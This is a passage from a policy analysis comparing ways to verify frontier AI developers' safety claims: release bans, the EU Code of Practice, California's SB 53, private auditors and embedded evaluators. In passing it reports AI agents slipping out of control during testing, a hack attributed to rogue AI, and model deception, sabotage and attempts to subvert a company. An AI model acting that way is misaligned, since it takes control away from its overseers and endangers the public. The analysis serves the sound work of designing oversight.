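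The objection that the state must still judge the proof is therefore correct. But judging a file is easier than searching a company for evidence, and a reviewer who finds the file inadequate can send it back, with the delay hurting the company. The ban also gives developers a reason to lend their best engineers to the evaluators, because they need a convincing clean result. An order for access can't make them do that.

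When regulators check few safety files, companies can sell products with gaps in their safety data, as happened under the EU's chemicals law, REACH. Since 2007, REACH has required companies to register a substance with safety data before selling it in quantity, a principle known as "no data, no market". The law originally required the EU's chemicals agency to check at least 5% of registrations in each quantity band. Many of the files it checked lacked important safety data, although the substances were already on sale. In 2020 the EU raised the minimum to 20%.

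A developer can also choose which evidence to submit. If a dangerous model has a 5% chance of passing any one safety test by luck, a developer that runs 20 independent tests has a 64% chance of getting at least one pass to submit. Medical researchers have dealt with a similar problem by registering trials before they start. An AI regulator could require developers to register safety tests in the same way, though it would need logs or a whistleblower to find unregistered tests.

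A ban on release doesn't cover models that only the company's staff use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks of losing control over AI arise during this internal use. Legislators could extend the ban to cover it, but the extension would be hard to enforce.

The largest difficulty is deciding what counts as proof, since nobody can yet reliably demonstrate that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A regulator that insisted on certainty would approve nothing, but accepting whatever tests the industry currently runs would let the industry set the standard. The first version of New York's RAISE Act avoided this problem by banning only unreasonably risky releases, which left the state to prove that a release was too risky.

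### The EU Code and the companies that refuse it

The AI Act uses a milder version of the same incentive. Its Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A company can show that it complies by following the Code of Practice or, if it doesn't sign, by other adequate means.

The AI Office checks whether companies that sign the Code keep their commitments, but the Commission can take those commitments into account when it sets a fine. The Commission also warns in its guidelines that companies outside the Code may get more requests for information and access. Meta refused to sign, so it has to explain its own system to officials who already know the signatories' systems.

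The Code names the risks that signatories must assess and the steps they must take, but each signatory defines its own levels of risk and the level it considers unacceptable. A developer could set its top level so high that no model ever reaches it. The AI Office can challenge this, but it would need a convincing argument for a lower limit.

Signatories send the AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each model. They keep the raw transcripts and test data unless the Commission asks for them. The Code also requires outside evaluation, but signatories can skip it if the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

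The AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence, and presented its plan to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. If the scores are public, a company will have trouble claiming that it couldn't find a suitable evaluator, or presenting a friendly consultant as independent.

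This design could fail if companies found refusing easier than signing. The AI Office's small safety unit can check several signatories against the same text, but it has to study each refuser's system separately and may do so less thoroughly. Defenders of the Code can reply that the Commission's powers to demand documents, test models and order changes apply to every company, whether or not it has signed. The Commission can also write binding common rules if it finds the Code inadequate, but it would then have to settle the technical details it left to the Code's independent chairs.

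### California's "trust but verify"

SB 53 gives the developer more freedom and the state fewer powers. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and can be fined for breaking it. The legislature chose the subjects the framework must cover, but the company decides what to promise on each. The developer must also publish a transparency report each time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

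The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends this approach, arguing that timely disclosures give the state the data it needs while leaving room for experimentation. AEI also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stricter rules, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law falls far short of protecting the public from catastrophic risks.

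In February 2026, weeks after the law took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first public allegation of a breach. It said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as high, and the framework called for protections against deception and sabotage by models with that rating. OpenAI replied that the protections were needed only for models with both high cyber risk and long-range autonomy, but admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026).

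So whether or not the company broke the rule, it had written the rule and then explained what it meant. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, pointed out that the law requires little more than adopting a plan of the company's choice and being honest about it. The attorney general's office told Fortune only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. It doesn't appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53 since.

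Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. If California treated safety frameworks the same way, developers would have a reason to write them clearly. Developers might respond by promising less, so the legislature would probably need to set a minimum for what they must promise.

SB 53 also lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years. The retained version is useful to an investigator who already knows which document to ask for.

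Ziosi explains that SB 53 is also meant to produce evidence for better rules later. The law did badly on that measure when Hugging Face was attacked. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state said the attack didn't meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. Scott Wiener, who wrote a stricter bill, thinks Newsom should have signed that one instead.

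California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then turned to older laws. His office subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued it on 16 November, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance. News reports of the suit don't mention a claim under SB 53. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

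No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI told CBS News, in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found. If the figures are right, the state learned of three times as many cases as the public knew about through an ordinary investigation. But Bonta's office says that OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions and that the full extent is unknown, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

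Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum penalty for a single breach of SB 53. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. His request for an order making OpenAI change its practices probably matters more.

California can't easily adjust SB 53 in response. Earlier drafts let the attorney general make rules on the law's definitions, but the final version instead has the Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The state has at least tried to build its own ability to check developers. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) describes Attorney General Rob Bonta's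 plan to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

Employees could also check companies, but the law offers them little if their employer retaliates. A whistleblower who sues can get a court order and legal fees (Regulatory Oversight, 2025), which may not reassure an engineer with valuable shares in the company.

### Auditors and private regulators

Starting in 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require annual audits of large developers, so someone outside each company will compare its conduct with its promises. Annual audits suit a company's procedures better than its models, which can be released and withdrawn between audits. In California, SB 813 originally proposed that the attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would get some protection from injury lawsuits. Another California bill, AB 1405, proposed a public register of auditors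 where people could report misconduct.

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) goes further, proposing that the government decide what results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators that can show they achieve them. Every covered company would have to buy one of these regulators' services. Hadfield and Clark expect competition among the regulators to make them invest in better methods, including automated checks that a public agency would be unlikely to build.

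Clark and Hadfield propose leaving the technical work to specialists while government decides how much risk the public should accept, because legislatures lack technical knowledge and industry bodies have no democratic authority to make that decision. When they wrote the proposal, Clark had ties to Anthropic and Hadfield to OpenAI.

Dean Ball's proposal in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* makes private oversight optional for developers. A developer that meets a private body's standard of care would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. Ball sees the voluntary design as a way to make private governance compete with the existing system. But a company that expects misuse claims to cost it $10 million a year won't accept oversight that costs it $20 million, so the incentive to participate is weak unless courts regularly hold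 developers liable for misuse.

A bill in Ohio offers a similar reward. A developer that submits to a licensed verifier would earn a "rebuttable presumption" of reasonable care, according to Hadfield and Freedman's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*. A court would assume that the developer had been careful unless the injured person proved otherwise. That person has the least access to the evidence, so the presumption makes sense only if the verifier is very good.

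If developers pay verifiers and can replace them, strict verifiers may lose business. Hadfield and Freedman answer that the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its independence were compromised or its methods became obsolete. Whether this threat works depends partly on how many clients the verifier has.

Suppose a verifier has several clients that are worth the same to it, and that it will certainly lose one by giving it a bad report. If it gives a false clean report instead, it keeps that client, but loses all of them if the government catches it. Honesty then pays when

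chance of being caught ≥ 1 ÷ number of clients

A 10% chance of being caught is enough to deter a verifier with ten clients from filing a false report, but the chance must be 50% if the verifier has only two. Because several verifiers would have to share a handful of frontier developers, each would have few clients, and the government would need to catch false reports very often.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a better arrangement. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and three other economists worked with the state's regulator to change the rules for some of the 473 plants in the study. For those plants, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. A second team repeated some of the measurements, and auditors later earned bonuses for accuracy.

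An experiment published in 2013 tested a new system for auditing pollution from industrial plants. Under the old system, in which companies chose their own auditors, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. The new system took that choice away from companies and added repeat measurements. Auditors under it were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants also reduced their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, we can't tell how much each change contributed.

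An AI regulator could collect fees from developers and assign the auditors itself, but repeating the auditors' measurements would be harder. Duflo's team needed only a probe and a chimney to repeat a measurement, while a second AI auditor would need the developer to provide the same models and records again.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside testers have often worked on terms the developer could control. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it received a version without safeguards and could read the model's raw reasoning. But METR (2026) disclosed that it worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what it published.

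Embedded evaluators are meant to see much more. Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the events behind the Hugging Face attack, because those events happened earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Apollo has since become one of OpenAI's embedded evaluators, so it has a stake in the idea, but its argument fits the incidents of 2026 well.

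Anthropic and OpenAI both promised embedded evaluation in September 2026 and have begun it on different terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Company laptops, office space and internal tools | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff |
| Publication | Anthropic can't block it | Two reports |
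| What the company can remove | Narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |
| Information from staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share it | Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI confirms it formally or Apollo establishes it independently |

The Anthropic column is based on UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. The OpenAI column is based on Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR and Apollo can both tell readers that the company removed something. Apollo can also say when OpenAI declined to confirm a finding, though readers would then know only that something was missing.

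Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible evaluators. But he argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, within limits agreed between the two. Another evaluator, Goodfire, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers, which he compares to contract work.

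How evaluators should be paid is also unsettled. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic pays another of its evaluators, the consultancy Accenture, directly, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the lab. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic, but it could still lose the partnership.

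Six evaluators also can't read very much. Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that such a team would spend most of its capacity just keeping up. If each of the six read 200 transcripts every working day, they would need about 30 years to read the 9.2 million that Anthropic flagged in its own review. They would use software to search, but would then depend on how well that software, possibly the developer's own, picked out the cases that mattered.

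Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sensibly proposes having evaluators verify or disprove specific safety claims. At OpenAI, one such claim is that models haven't tried to subvert the company during internal use. A small team can look for counterexamples to that claim more easily than it can audit everything. The company may still influence which claims the team examines.

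Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where supervisors place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. But those inspectors work for the state, and a bank can't remove them. Even so, when the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, in 2009 to review its supervision before the financial crisis, he found that its staff had been too deferential to the banks. The European Commission says the AI Office is considering safeguards against such deference in its study of embedded evaluation, including rotating evaluators and requiring waiting periods between jobs.

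A law could turn the voluntary arrangement into something closer to bank supervision by requiring developers to give evaluators access, paying the evaluators from a common fund and having them report to the regulator. Officials would then get regular information about models during training and internal use, which rules that apply only at release don't provide. The evaluators would still need the company's engineers to show them where to look.

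### What each design still needs

The table assumes that each design works alone, although a government could combine them.

| Design | Access to models | Compute data | Incident reports | Changes to a model in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof on the developer | The developer offers it in order to win approval, but only for models it wants to release | Still needed to find out who must apply | Still needed after release | The state can refuse or suspend approval; the developer must fix the model |
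| EU Code with legal backstop | The Commission can order it | The developer calculates and reports its own | The developer must report, but first has to notice the incident | The Commission can demand them; the developer carries them out |
| California's SB 53 | No right to test; the state reads documents | The developer counts its own | Required only for a narrow set of incidents | No power in SB 53 to order them; the state can sue under other laws |
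| Outside auditors or private regulators | The checker needs it from the developer | The checker can inspect records if its mandate covers them | The checker can search logs if it gets them | A checker can withhold certification; the developer makes the change |
| Embedded evaluators | The deepest, for as long as the company or the law allows | Available inside the company if the agreed scope includes it | Evaluators can find unreported incidents, but can't read everything | None; evaluators can only publish or advise |
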